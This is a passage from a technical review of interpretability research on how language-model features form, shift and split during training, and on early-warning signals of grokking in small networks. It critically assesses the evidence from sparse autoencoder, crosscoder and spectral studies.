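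| Lasting | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Broad but less persistent | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Narrow | −0.01 | 0.24 |

The lasting features mattered most in both models, but their advantage is clear only in the larger one, because the confidence intervals for the top two rows overlap in the smaller one.

In Pythia-160M, nearly all of the increase in loss from removing lasting features came from 19 that were hard to interpret, many of which responded to damaged characters or fragments of text. Removing only these 19 raised the loss by 0.91, while removing the other 32, which had clearer meanings, raised it by 0.001. The lasting features that the model depends on therefore mostly handle odd pieces of text rather than represent early concepts.

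At step 1,000, the lasting features already fired in patterns similar to their final ones, but their directions did not yet resemble their final directions. Replacing their directions in the final model with those from step 1,000 raised the loss by 0.96, about as much as removing the features. A feature can evidently keep its role while its direction changes, much as the neurons that carry Python grammar in OpenCoder change.

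### From tokens to concepts, and from one language to two

In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) avoided much of the problem of matching features between checkpoints by starting each autoencoder from the one for the previous checkpoint. Each dictionary entry keeps the same number across checkpoints, so researchers can track how its meaning changes. They call the method SAE-Track, and their main results come from one layer of Pythia-410M.

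Token-level features respond to one word, such as "century", while concept-level features respond to related words, such as "authentication" and "getRole()". In a random sample of 256 features, some token-level features kept their meaning throughout training. Others shifted to a different token or to a concept, and some features that started as noise came to represent a token or a concept. A shift could mean that the network repurposed an existing feature, or that the autoencoder reused an entry whose old feature had faded.

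To measure how a feature forms, Xu and colleagues took the 25 inputs that activated it most at the end of training. At each checkpoint, they calculated how similar the model's activations were across these inputs, then subtracted the similarity across random inputs. Token-level features scored high from the start, while concept-level features rose gradually. The high early scores are unsurprising, because even a random network tends to give similar activations to copies of the same token. The gradual rise for concepts is more informative, although the inputs were chosen using the finished model. Feature directions often kept drifting after the meaning had settled, which agrees with Stecher and colleagues' findings.

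A bilingual model shows a similar move towards abstraction. In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) trained separate autoencoders on six checkpoints of a 1.8-billion-parameter model pretrained mainly on English and Japanese. They classified a feature as belonging to one language if at least 90% of the texts that activated it most were in that language, and as mixed otherwise.

At first, most features responded to both English and Japanese, but only because they activated on seemingly random tokens. By the middle of training, more features were specific to one language, such as a feature for the English word "known" and another for the Japanese word for "equipment". The share of features that responded to both languages later rose again because they captured meanings the languages share. For example, one feature in the final model responds to passages that define a term in either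 language. In a hand-labelled sample of 100 features per checkpoint, token-level features became more common first and concept-level features later.

Inaba and colleagues did not match features across checkpoints, so they can't tell whether an English feature and a Japanese feature merged or a new bilingual feature replaced them. The share of mixed features also rises and falls during training, but the early mixed features have little in common with the late ones, so counts alone can mislead.

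### Causal importance moves between features

A feature can persist but stop mattering for a task. Ge and colleagues tested this on sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", in which the verb must agree with a noun several words earlier. They used gradients to estimate how much each feature of Pythia-160M contributed to the correct verb form at each checkpoint. Features for plural nouns became important first. Features that mark phrases like "near the desk", or the end of such a phrase, became important later, and which of them contributed most changed over training. At every checkpoint, deleting a few dozen of the top features was enough to disrupt performance.

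Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, made such shifts their main subject. They trained crosscoders on groups of two or three checkpoints from Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about 1 billion parameters. For each feature and checkpoint, they estimated the indirect effect *I*, which is how far removing the feature would shift the model from the correct answer towards the wrong one. They then compared the feature's effects across checkpoints:

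$$\mathrm{RelIE}_t = \frac{|I_t|}{\sum_s |I_s|}.$$

If a feature has effects of 3, 1 and 0 at three checkpoints, its scores are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

Pythia-1B's accuracy on agreement rose from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens (roughly steps 60 to 2,000), then levelled off. The table gives the scores of four features at three checkpoints.

| Feature in Pythia-1B | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
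|---|---|---|---|
| Word ending "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Singular "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Of the 100 features with the largest effects, many mattered at both of the later checkpoints, as expected when accuracy is the same, but many others mattered almost exclusively at one. The model therefore kept changing how it solved the task long after its accuracy stopped improving. The newer features tended to be more grammatical and less tied to particular tokens.

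It is harder to tell whether the early stage comes before or after changes in behaviour, because accuracy on subject-verb agreement rises in the same period in which Ge and colleagues see most features begin to form. *Learning to Read Out* shows that some information is present slightly before it appears in the outputs. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B scores "is" above "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", but applying the final model's output matrix to the same hidden state scores "are" higher.

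BLOOM, a multilingual model, changed in a similar way. Bayazit and colleagues compared the ten most important agreement features for each language. The overlap between English, French, Spanish and Portuguese fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion training tokens, then rose clearly between 55 and 341 billion, although accuracy barely changed after 55 billion. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of the features Hindi did share detected punctuation and brackets.

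### Replacement, addition or spreading

These results mostly show importance shifting to new features while some old ones remain. There is less evidence that the total number of features grows. Excluding the layer that collapsed, Stecher and colleagues found 2,440 active features in Pythia-160M at step 1,000 and 2,371 at the end, so about as many features appeared as disappeared. However, their autoencoders always use 32 features per input, which could hide some growth.

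None of the studies shows that one feature's function spread across several features. The agreement task comes closest, because features for plural nouns and for intervening phrases all contribute to it. But those features have different functions, and a model needs more of them to handle harder sentences, so adding them is new learning rather than redistribution.

RelIE can't show whether a task has spread over more features, because it compares one feature's effects across checkpoints rather than all the features' effects at one checkpoint. Suppose feature A has an effect of 1 early in training and 0.5 late, while feature B has no effect early and 0.5 late. The task has spread from one feature to two, evenly. If B's late effect were 5 instead, B would account for 91% of the late total, and the task would again be concentrated in one feature. In both cases, A's RelIE scores are 0.67 early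 and 0.33 late, and B's are 0 and 1. The participation ratio of all the effects at each checkpoint would distinguish the two cases.

The merging of features across languages contradicts the pattern of features spreading across more of the network. If one feature for relative pronouns replaces separate ones for "that" and "que", fewer features carry the same information. The move from tokens to concepts may have a similar effect when one feature for plural nouns replaces several word detectors.

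Some of the apparent replacement may come from the method, since a crosscoder sometimes gives a single lasting concept several entries in succession.

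## Feature splitting: a change in the network or in the dictionary

A dictionary of features can change even if the network does not. A larger dictionary often replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones, which *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) called feature splitting. Networks may also divide broad concepts into finer ones as they learn. If a dictionary fitted to a late checkpoint has more and narrower features than one fitted to an early checkpoint, the difference could come from the dictionary or from the network.

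### One network, several dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same 512-neuron layer of a small transformer. For example, a dictionary with 512 entries had one entry for text in base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A dictionary with 4,096 entries had three such entries, and one with 16,384 had many more.

Of the three entries, one responds mainly to letters, another to digits, and the last to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Two neighbouring digits normally form a single token, so a single-digit token is rarely followed by another digit. The digit entry therefore raises the probability of a digit coming next much less than the letter entry does. This distinction exists in the network whichever dictionary one uses, but the smallest dictionary does not show it.

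Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features, many of them tightly clustered, and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster. As the dictionary grows, features can merge as well as split, so the summaries don't form a neat tree.

A single dictionary can also contain both broad and narrow entries. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) found "feature families", each with a broad parent and several narrower children, within single dictionaries for scientific abstracts. Finding both kinds in one dictionary is therefore not evidence of which the network learned first.

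### Why sparsity can favour narrow entries

The word "short" starts with S, so a feature for the word never occurs without the feature for its first letter. If a dictionary had a separate entry for each, both would be active on "short". It can instead use a single entry for the word that combines the two directions, and leave the general S entry inactive. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this feature absorption, because the narrow entry takes over some of the broad one's cases.

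If the two directions have length 1 and are at right angles, their sum has length √2, or about 1.41. Reconstructing that sum takes a total strength of 2 with separate entries but only 1.41 with one combined entry, so the combined entry has a lower sparsity penalty. If every case of the broad feature gets a combined entry, the broad entry is never active and the split is complete.

Chanin and colleagues tested this with four artificial features, one present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one rare feature could occur only with the common one, the rare feature's dictionary entry absorbed the common feature's direction. By the same arithmetic, this lowers the average total strength of the two entries from 0.30 to 0.27 without reducing accuracy.

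The "short" example comes from Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. Deleting the entry for "short" affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than deleting any other entry. But deleting only the part of the entry's direction that a linear probe does not associate with S had no significant effect. The network therefore still represented the first letter of "short" in the usual direction, and the exception for this word was only in the dictionary. Across the Gemma dictionaries, splitting was more common at higher sparsity. Absorption increased with both sparsity and dictionary size.

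Sparsity can also favour broad entries. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider *k* related concepts that occur together, such as several kinds of fruit. (They use "absorption" for the merging of narrow features into a broad one, which is nearly the opposite of Chanin and colleagues' meaning.) Each concept has a shared direction plus a residual of its own, of length α. Separate entries leave no error but require *k* active entries. One shared entry leaves a squared error of *k*α². If each active entry costs λ, the shared entry is cheaper when

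$$\lambda + k\alpha^2 < k\lambda, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With two concepts and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5.

This formula suggests that the dictionary could split a feature as the network trains only because the activations changed in size. If λ is 1, the dictionary in this example should use one shared entry. If training then doubles the length of every activation vector, α becomes 1, the threshold rises to 2, and separate entries give a lower loss. Rescaling the activations of every checkpoint to the same average length would prevent this.

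### Continuous concepts

Some concepts don't divide naturally into a set number of parts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B represents concepts such as temperature, age and colour along smooth curves or surfaces. A small group of dictionary entries could together describe a whole curve, or each entry could cover a short stretch of it.

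Real dictionaries mixed these two solutions. In artificial data, the result depended on how many entries could be active at once. A compact group described each shape best when about four were active. When more were active, many redundant entries responded to each point.

Different random starting weights can produce different, equally valid tilings of the same curve. A dictionary with twelve temperature entries instead of five may therefore have divided an unchanged curve more finely.

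Splitting also can't isolate every concept. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that the joint activation of a group of ReLU entries can pick out a concept exactly only if no other inputs lie between the concept's members. If temperatures lay on a straight line, two entries could mark the lukewarm ones, but no such group could mark every temperature except lukewarm.

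### Very large activations

Many language models have massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the middle layers of ten models and found that one direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

An autoencoder can reconstruct this direction with one entry that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and whose other components cancel out. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) add up to (1.2, 0). Infinitely many combinations work, so each random start tends to produce a different one. Deleting one of these entries breaks the cancellation and can do a lot of damage, so the entry looks important.

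In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 entries whose deletion did the most damage had no counterpart in a dictionary trained from another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 random entries. The three larger Pythia models in the study, including Pythia-160M, gave similar results.

This raises a doubt about the deletion test in Pythia-160M, where removing 19 hard-to-interpret features caused nearly all the damage. Some of those features could be fragments of a dominant direction. However, the features recurred in dictionaries for several checkpoints, which is some evidence against that explanation.

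A dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left a third of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Dictionaries for two checkpoints could therefore have equally good reconstruction scores and still differ in how well they describe most features.

Delisle and Tan's remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and add it back to the output. In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 entries then recurred with a new seed. Across whole dictionaries, though, only 44% to 68% of entries recurred. Much of the apparent change between two checkpoints could thus come from the random start alone. (Adding a penalty on the total strength of the entries also made the most important ones much more reproducible.)

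### How networks divide concepts

Theory also gives reasons to expect networks themselves to learn broad distinctions first and divide them later. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves the training equations of deep linear networks, which multiply their input by two or more weight matrices with no nonlinear function in between.

Suppose such a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. A singular value decomposition separates the correlations between items and properties into independent distinctions, each with a strength *s*. A distinction is stronger when it involves more items and properties. For example, if four properties are 1 for both animals and −1 for both plants, the distinction between animals and plants has strength √(4 × 4) = 4. If two more properties are 1 for the canary, −1 for the salmon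 and 0 for the plants, the distinction between bird and fish has strength √(2 × 2) = 2.

If the inputs are uncorrelated and a network with two matrices starts from small, balanced weights, the learned strength *a* of each distinction follows

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a),$$

where τ sets the timescale. Growth is slow while *a* is tiny, then speeds up, and stops when *a* reaches *s*. Getting from a small starting value ε to within ε of *s* takes about

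$$t = \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}.$$

With τ = 1 and ε = 0.001, this takes 2.07 units of time for the strong distinction and 3.80 for the weak one. Halving the strength doesn't quite double the time, because the logarithm also gets smaller.

| Time | Animal or plant (final strength 4) | Bird or fish (final strength 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 3.90 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 1.20 |
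| 3 | 4.00 | 1.98 |

At time 1, the canary and salmon have similar activation vectors in the hidden layer, so one dictionary entry for animals describes both fairly well. By time 3, their vectors are far apart, and a dictionary might use two entries. This would look like feature splitting, but the network itself has added a distinction.

The order in which a network learns distinctions depends on having more than one weight matrix. A network with a single matrix can represent the same functions, but it learns every distinction at the same relative speed, with each reaching 63% of its final strength at time 1.

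A later paper by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, shows that broad distinctions are the strongest in data generated by a branching tree. But if the categories at a middle level differ sharply enough, the distinctions between them can be the strongest, and the network then learns those first. The theory therefore predicts that networks learn strong patterns before weak ones, which often but not always means broad before fine. In the 2013 experiments, a network with tanh neurons behaved much like the linear one, though Saxe and colleagues caution that this probably depends on the problem.

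### Evidence from language models

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, extend the theory to predicting words. They analyse a table of which words can follow each context, and argue that a simplified model learns the table's strongest distinctions fastest. In a small set of sentences about organisms, the strongest distinction separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. The simplified model gives each context a freely adjustable vector, whereas a transformer has to compute that vector from the text.

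Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, tested the order in which categories separate in a transformer trained on an artificial grammar. The grammar's broad word categories divide into middle-level categories and then into local ones. They looked at how the token embeddings clustered, without using a sparse autoencoder. The broad categories had separated by step 24,000, the middle-level ones by step 69,000 and the local ones by step 134,000. This is good evidence that a transformer can divide categories as it trains, at least when the data have a clear hierarchy like this one.

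The evidence from real text is less clear. *Learning to Read Out* used linear probes to look for 35 categories of words in the output matrix of Pythia-160M. All of them became detectable between training steps 128 and 1,000, including 19 at step 256. Probes don't use a dictionary, so splitting in the dictionary can't explain this. But the categories appeared close together in time, and their timing doesn't show broad ones dividing into narrow ones.

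Dictionary studies of language models mostly report the opposite order, from single words or word parts to concepts, as Bayazit and colleagues did for subject-verb agreement. This doesn't necessarily contradict the theory, since a common word ending can be a stronger pattern than a broad but subtle category. But it does mean we shouldn't assume that features will be narrower late in training.

### How to tell the two explanations apart

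Suppose a dictionary has one base64 entry at an early checkpoint and three at a later one. Using the same dictionary size at both checkpoints rules out a larger dictionary as the explanation. Stecher and colleagues compared Pythia checkpoints this way. However, a dictionary of fixed size can still divide some features more finely if the network stops using others, which frees their entries.

Another option is to share one dictionary across checkpoints. Ge and colleagues did this with crosscoders, as did Bayazit and colleagues. *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) describes a simpler version, in which one sparse autoencoder is fitted to the last checkpoint of a 12-billion-parameter model and applied to earlier ones. The autoencoder's entries are fixed, so they cannot split. Fewer than 3% of its concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps. But feature directions drift during training, so the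 final dictionary could miss a concept that the early network represented in another direction. Crosscoders allow for drift, but their results depend on which checkpoints they include, as with the early-fading features in Pythia-1B.

Refitting the dictionary with new random seeds shows how much dictionaries differ when the network is the same. Delisle and Tan did this for finished models. In a training study, one could fit several dictionaries at each checkpoint and count a split only if it appears consistently at the later checkpoint and not at the earlier one.

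Interventions on the network can test the two explanations most directly. Even an untrained network gives letters and digits different activations, so a probe that tells them apart doesn't show that the network uses the difference. One could take the early network's activation for a digit in base64 text, replace the part that distinguishes it from a letter, and see whether the next-token predictions change as expected. If they do, the early network already made the distinction, and the later dictionary only gave it separate entries. If they change only at the later checkpoint, the network itself has changed.

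Chanin and colleagues' experiment on "short" is a test of this kind, but they ran it on a finished model. Ge and colleagues deleted features at successive checkpoints, and Stecher and colleagues deleted them from final models. Both showed that the features matter to the network, but neither tracked a broad feature as it divided into narrow ones.

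## Warning signals before grokking

A useful warning signal must appear before behaviour changes and must not appear in networks whose behaviour never changes. Small arithmetic tasks are good for testing such signals because researchers can train many networks on them and check whether a signal predicts the sudden jump in test accuracy.

### What a fair test requires

Howe (2026) argues in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* that studies of early-warning signals rarely score them as forecasts. In a fair test, researchers fix the alarm rule before looking at the runs used for scoring, then report both the lead time and how often the alarm goes off in runs where the network never groks. Without such runs, an alarm that always went off at step 1,000 would look perfect if every network grokked later.

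Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, come close to this standard. They followed the probabilities that small transformers gave to the right answers on 100 training examples, and fitted a linear model to how the distribution changed within short windows of training. A large error in this model means that the outputs are changing in an unusual way. Their main rule raises an alarm when the error exceeds ten times the run's baseline in two consecutive windows. They scored it on 5 runs that grokked and 12 that did not:

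| Error needed for an alarm | Grokking runs detected | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not reported |

Under the main rule, only four of the ten alarms were correct. The lead time is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 142 to 2,426 steps. In networks trained from another set of random seeds, the same rule detected none of the grokking runs.

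### Entropy falls before test accuracy rises

The best-documented signal is the entropy of a network's activations. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, calculate

$$\tilde H = \frac{\ln \mathrm{ER}}{\ln d},$$

where ER is the effective rank of the activations and *d* is the number of dimensions. It ranges from 0, when one direction has all the variance, to 1, when every direction has the same amount.

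Ten one-layer transformers trained on 20% of the pairs modulo 97 fitted the training pairs within about 500 steps but took an average of 14,360 steps to reach 99% test accuracy. Meanwhile, entropy fell from about 0.78 to 0.61, which in 128 dimensions corresponds to a fall in effective rank from about 44 to 19.

In five further runs, the researchers measured Fourier alignment, the average correlation between each of the ten directions with the most variance and the wave in *a* + *b* that best matched it. Alignment rose from 0.115, roughly chance level, to about 0.25 during memorization and 0.62 at grokking. Before grokking, it correlated with entropy at −0.82. The fall in entropy therefore reflects the activations concentrating on the waves that solve the task.

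The reported lead time of 1,020 steps is based on a rule that is triggered by a drop of more than 0.05 over five measurements, or about 1,000 steps. A drop this large preceded grokking in all ten runs, but with so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 69%. On a different task, combining permutations of five objects, the rule worked in only five of ten runs. Truong and colleagues attribute the misses to how quickly those networks grokked.

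They also describe 0.609 as a critical threshold that entropy crosses before grokking, but it is the average entropy *at* grokking. Individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so in some of them entropy was still above 0.609 when the network grokked.

### How well entropy predicts the timing

To forecast the remaining time, Truong and colleagues fitted the formula

$$\Delta T = 245{,}000\,(\tilde H - 0.609)^{1.65}.$$

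The formula predicts about 5,500 more steps before grokking when the entropy is 0.1 above the threshold. It explained 54% of the variation in remaining time, while a similar formula based on the size of the weights explained only 7%. The prediction for a single run has a 95% interval of about ±6,000 steps, which is wide when grokking takes 14,000 steps.

Their headline error of 4.1% looks much better, but it applies to forecasts made just before grokking, when predicting that the network is about to grok would be almost exactly right. They also report an average advance warning of 12,370 steps, but they count from the first forecast within 20% of the true grokking time, which nobody could have identified during the run. An untrained network's entropy of 0.78 gives a forecast of about 13,300 steps, close to the average grokking time for these runs, so early forecasts may be accurate mainly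 because most runs take a similar time to grok.

### Does falling entropy cause grokking?

Truong and colleagues mixed 10% of another example's activation vector into each vector during training, which delayed grokking by 5,020 steps on average. When they also rescaled the weights to match their normal size, the delay was 8,304 steps, and 28 of 30 networks grokked. They conclude that falling entropy, not the size of the weights, mainly drives grokking, though they acknowledge that mixing could have side effects.

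The side effects could explain the whole delay. If the examples in a batch are independent, mixing multiplies the variance in every direction by the same factor, 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Each direction's share of the variance stays the same, so mixing doesn't directly change entropy. But it blurs the information that the network needs to answer each example, which might slow learning first and keep entropy high as a result. The researchers also report that mixing kept entropy above the threshold, yet all ten networks in the first version of the experiment grokked, which would mean that networks can grok without crossing the threshold.

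A collapse in entropy isn't sufficient for grokking either. The researchers trained a multilayer perceptron, a network without attention, on addition modulo 41. Its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. Fourier alignment never rose above about 0.05, so the activations had concentrated on directions unrelated to the solution. Other networks without attention do grok, including Swaroop's, so the lack of attention alone doesn't explain the failure. Checking Fourier alignment as well as entropy would have avoided this false alarm, but that check was possible only because the researchers already knew what the solution looks like.

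### Neurons that share a frequency

Sivasankar (2026), in *Circuit Synchronization Precedes Generalization*, proposed a measure of agreement between neurons, the Frequency Synchronization Degree (FSD). It starts by averaging each neuron's activation over all pairs with the same sum and finding the strongest frequency in the result. If *q* is the share of neurons that have the most common strongest frequency, then

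$$\mathrm{FSD} = \frac{q-c}{1-c}, \qquad c = \frac{1}{\lfloor p/2\rfloor}.$$

Here *c* is the share of neurons that each frequency would have if neurons were divided evenly among the frequencies. With *p* = 97 there are 48 frequencies, so if half of the neurons share one frequency, FSD is 0.49.

In nine two-layer transformers learning addition with five moduli, FSD reached 0.8 between 500 and 3,000 steps before grokking, with a mean lead of 1,722 steps. The checkpoints were 500 steps apart, so the shortest leads were one checkpoint long. All nine runs grokked, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

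FSD also came before a measure that Sivasankar calls a version of excluded loss. That measure reached its threshold at grokking in eight runs and 1,500 steps after grokking in the ninth. It is closer to restricted loss, because it keeps the main frequencies rather than deleting them. Its threshold of 0.5 is low enough that the network must nearly have solved the task to reach it. Nanda and colleagues found that restricted loss starts to fall well before test loss, so with a higher threshold this measure could have come before FSD.

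The forking experiment asked what happens between synchronization and grokking. Sivasankar took one network at step 1,000, when its FSD was 0.84 and its test accuracy 11%, and continued training with six different strengths of weight decay:

| Weight decay after the fork | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps from fork to grokking | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | never |

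Up to a weight decay of 3, the delay is exactly 3,000 divided by the weight decay. Sivasankar concluded that the network had finished computing its solution by step 1,000 and then only had to lose its memorised answers.

Weight decay affected the delay, but the experiment never changed synchronization, so it can't show that synchronization causes anything. The solution was also incomplete at step 1,000, when a typical neuron in the measured layer still needed four frequencies to account for 90% of its variation with the sum. That number did not fall to one until step 2,500. Deleting that layer's neurons from the trained network lowered accuracy only from 99.8% to 88%, so most of the computation apparently happened elsewhere.

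Sivasankar has since withdrawn the causal claim and the claim that FSD is the earliest predictor. The revised paper does not rely on the nine addition runs, partly because some tables gave different synchronization steps for the same run. The original significance test was also faulty because it shuffled the frequencies among the neurons, which can't change how many neurons share the most common frequency.

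The revision instead compares trained networks with untrained ones, using 20 seeds for each of nine tasks (multiplication with three moduli and six other group operations). Memorization came before synchronization, and synchronization predicted the time of grokking poorly. The revision also corrects a claim that synchronization comes late in multiplication. Multiplication modulo a prime becomes addition if each number is written as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. In at least 18 of 20 runs modulo 97, synchronization became visible earlier with the numbers ordered by their exponents than in ordinary numerical order, so someone who didn't know the right ordering would have detected it later.

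### An instability that begins almost immediately

*Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) reports a much earlier signal. Yang attaches a separate model that describes the network's activations as several round clusters and does not affect the network's training. The clusters all have the same precision β (the inverse of their variance), and their centres all start at the average activation.

If the activations have variance σ² in some direction, the curvature of the cluster model's loss for moving the centres apart in that direction is proportional to

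$$\beta\,(1-\beta\sigma^2).$$

When this is positive, the centres stay together. When it is negative, the arrangement is unstable and the centres separate. The first direction to become unstable is the one with the largest variance, at the critical precision

$$\beta_c = \frac{1}{\sigma^2_{\max}}.$$

For example, if the largest variance is 4, the critical precision is 0.25. Clusters with a precision of 0.5 are then too narrow to cover the data from one central position. Near this point, the distance ε between the centres follows

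$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt} = (\beta-\beta_c)\,\varepsilon - a\,\varepsilon^3 + \text{noise},$$

where *a* is positive. This is a pitchfork bifurcation, in which one stable state becomes unstable and two new ones appear. If ε starts out tiny, it can grow exponentially for a long time before anyone notices, much as the attention model lingers near a saddle point.

Yang tested this in one-layer transformers learning modular addition. In the main setting, β passed $\beta_c$ around step 37, before the network had memorised its training data, and the network grokked around step 8,900. But β also passed $\beta_c$ around step 36 in all three runs without weight decay, and none of those grokked within 50,000 steps. By the end, their ratio of β to $\beta_c$ was higher than in any network that grokked. The crossing means that the activations have spread out enough for the cluster model to divide them,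 but it is a poor predictor of whether the network will generalise.

Yang argues that the ratio and the strength of weight decay together predict roughly when a network will grok. Nearly all of the predictive power comes from weight decay, because the crossing happens at about the same step at every strength. Across six strengths, the grokking time was roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1.23}$, where λ is the strength of weight decay, and rose from 8,900 steps at λ = 1 to 147,167 at λ = 0.1. Yang presents this power law as an empirical fit, not a prediction of the theory. The equation for ε describes the cluster centres rather than the network's weights, so it doesn't explain why the network takes so long to grok.

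### Predicting the delay from the size of the weights

The norm-separation delay law explains the wait by how long weight decay takes to shrink the weights. Truong and colleagues assume that memorising requires larger weights than the general solution. Let $V_{\mathrm{mem}}$ be the sum of squared weights at memorization and $V_{\mathrm{post}}$ the sum after grokking. The law states that

$$T_{\mathrm{grok}} - T_{\mathrm{mem}} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{V_{\mathrm{mem}}}{V_{\mathrm{post}}},$$

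up to bounded constants. With ordinary gradient descent, γ is the learning rate times weight decay, and with AdamW, the version of Adam used in most of these studies, it is at least that large. The logarithm appears because weight decay removes a fixed fraction of each weight per step. In their experiments, $V_{\mathrm{mem}}$ was between 7.5 and 28.5 times $V_{\mathrm{post}}$. According to the law, going from the lowest ratio to the highest lengthens the delay by only about two thirds, while halving weight decay doubles it.

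The evidence comes from 293 runs on modular addition, modular multiplication and sparse parity (deciding whether a few selected bits contain an odd number of ones). The predicted dependence on weight decay fitted the data well (*R*² = 0.97), as did the dependence on learning rate (0.92). On sparse parity, the weights grew instead of shrinking, and all 15 runs generalised without a delay, as the law predicts. Yang's results fit less well, because cutting weight decay tenfold lengthened training about 17-fold instead of tenfold.

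Forecasts made at the moment of memorization, using a method based on the law, had an average error of 34.6% across 60 seeds. Forecasting at this point is a more meaningful test than forecasting just before grokking. However, $V_{\mathrm{post}}$ isn't known until the network has grokked, so a forecast needs an estimate of it. The law predicts how long grokking will take if it happens, but not whether it will.

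Weight size is also easy to decouple from grokking. Howe set alarm rules using ordinary runs on handwritten digits, then applied them to runs that held weight size fixed or altered training in other ways. In these runs, the median lead of the alarm based on weight size dropped to zero. Wang and colleagues found that weight size almost perfectly distinguished runs that grokked from runs that didn't, but when they used it to predict when grokking would happen, it raised no alarms beforehand. Their runs used different strengths of weight decay, which directly changes weight size, so the distinction may partly reflect the training settings.

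### Weight updates along a few directions

Another signal comes from changes in the weights. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026) measured the main directions of the updates to a transformer's attention weights, using 20 consecutive updates at a time. The spectral edge is the point where a few strong directions separate from the rest. Xu tracked the difference in strength between the second and third directions. It shrank by a factor of 15 to 110 in all 12 runs that grokked, but in only 1 of the 24 that didn't.

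These controls are better than those in most studies, though 18 of the 24 runs had no weight decay. The other six are a harder test because they had the same weight decay as the grokking runs, but on tasks that the networks failed to learn. The single false alarm was among these six. More importantly, Xu compared values from early in training with values from after grokking, so the comparison can distinguish the two kinds of run only in hindsight. The difference is also not adjusted for the size of the updates, so if every update became a third as long, it would shrink ninefold without any change in direction.

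Each strong direction was spread almost evenly over all the attention heads, and moving the weights along it changed the activations in about 40 of 128 possible directions. For addition, however, a single Fourier frequency mainly determined which inputs this movement affected most. The update was therefore spread across the network and concentrated in its effect on inputs at the same time.

### Useful structure without grokking

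Alarms have the most trouble with runs in which a network develops the right internal structure but never uses it. For example, Swaroop's networks trained on wrong labels contained waves that could solve the task, but the networks still failed. When Howe included such networks among runs on modular arithmetic, no alarm rule could keep false alarms to 5%, because they showed stronger signs of progress than successful networks did before grokking. Another spectral signal had seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but in a follow-up test it raised false alarms and mostly detected that the researchers had altered training.

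### No signal of later spreading

Falling entropy and synchronizing frequencies show that Fourier structure is forming and becoming concentrated. The size of the weights tracks the removal of memorized answers. The error in Wang and colleagues' linear model shows that the outputs have changed, but not what happened inside the network. None of these signals detects a representation spreading out after it has formed.

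After grokking, entropy kept falling in all ten of Truong and colleagues' main runs. It fell by another 0.039 on average before training ended, to a level that corresponds to an effective rank of about 16. Entropy would have risen if the activations had started to use more directions. Copying would be harder to detect, because a neuron that duplicates another adds no new direction, so entropy need not rise. FSD could also miss the copy, because the two neurons would share a frequency.

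Almost all of this evidence comes from one- or two-layer networks learning arithmetic or closely related group operations, often with ten or fewer runs per setting. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry (2026)* also covers turning simple commands into sequences of actions and matching brackets. Its signal, a measure of the loss landscape's shape, must exceed both ten times its initial level and a fixed minimum. The minimum keeps noise from looking like a large increase when the initial level is near zero.

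## Warning signals in multi-task models and language models

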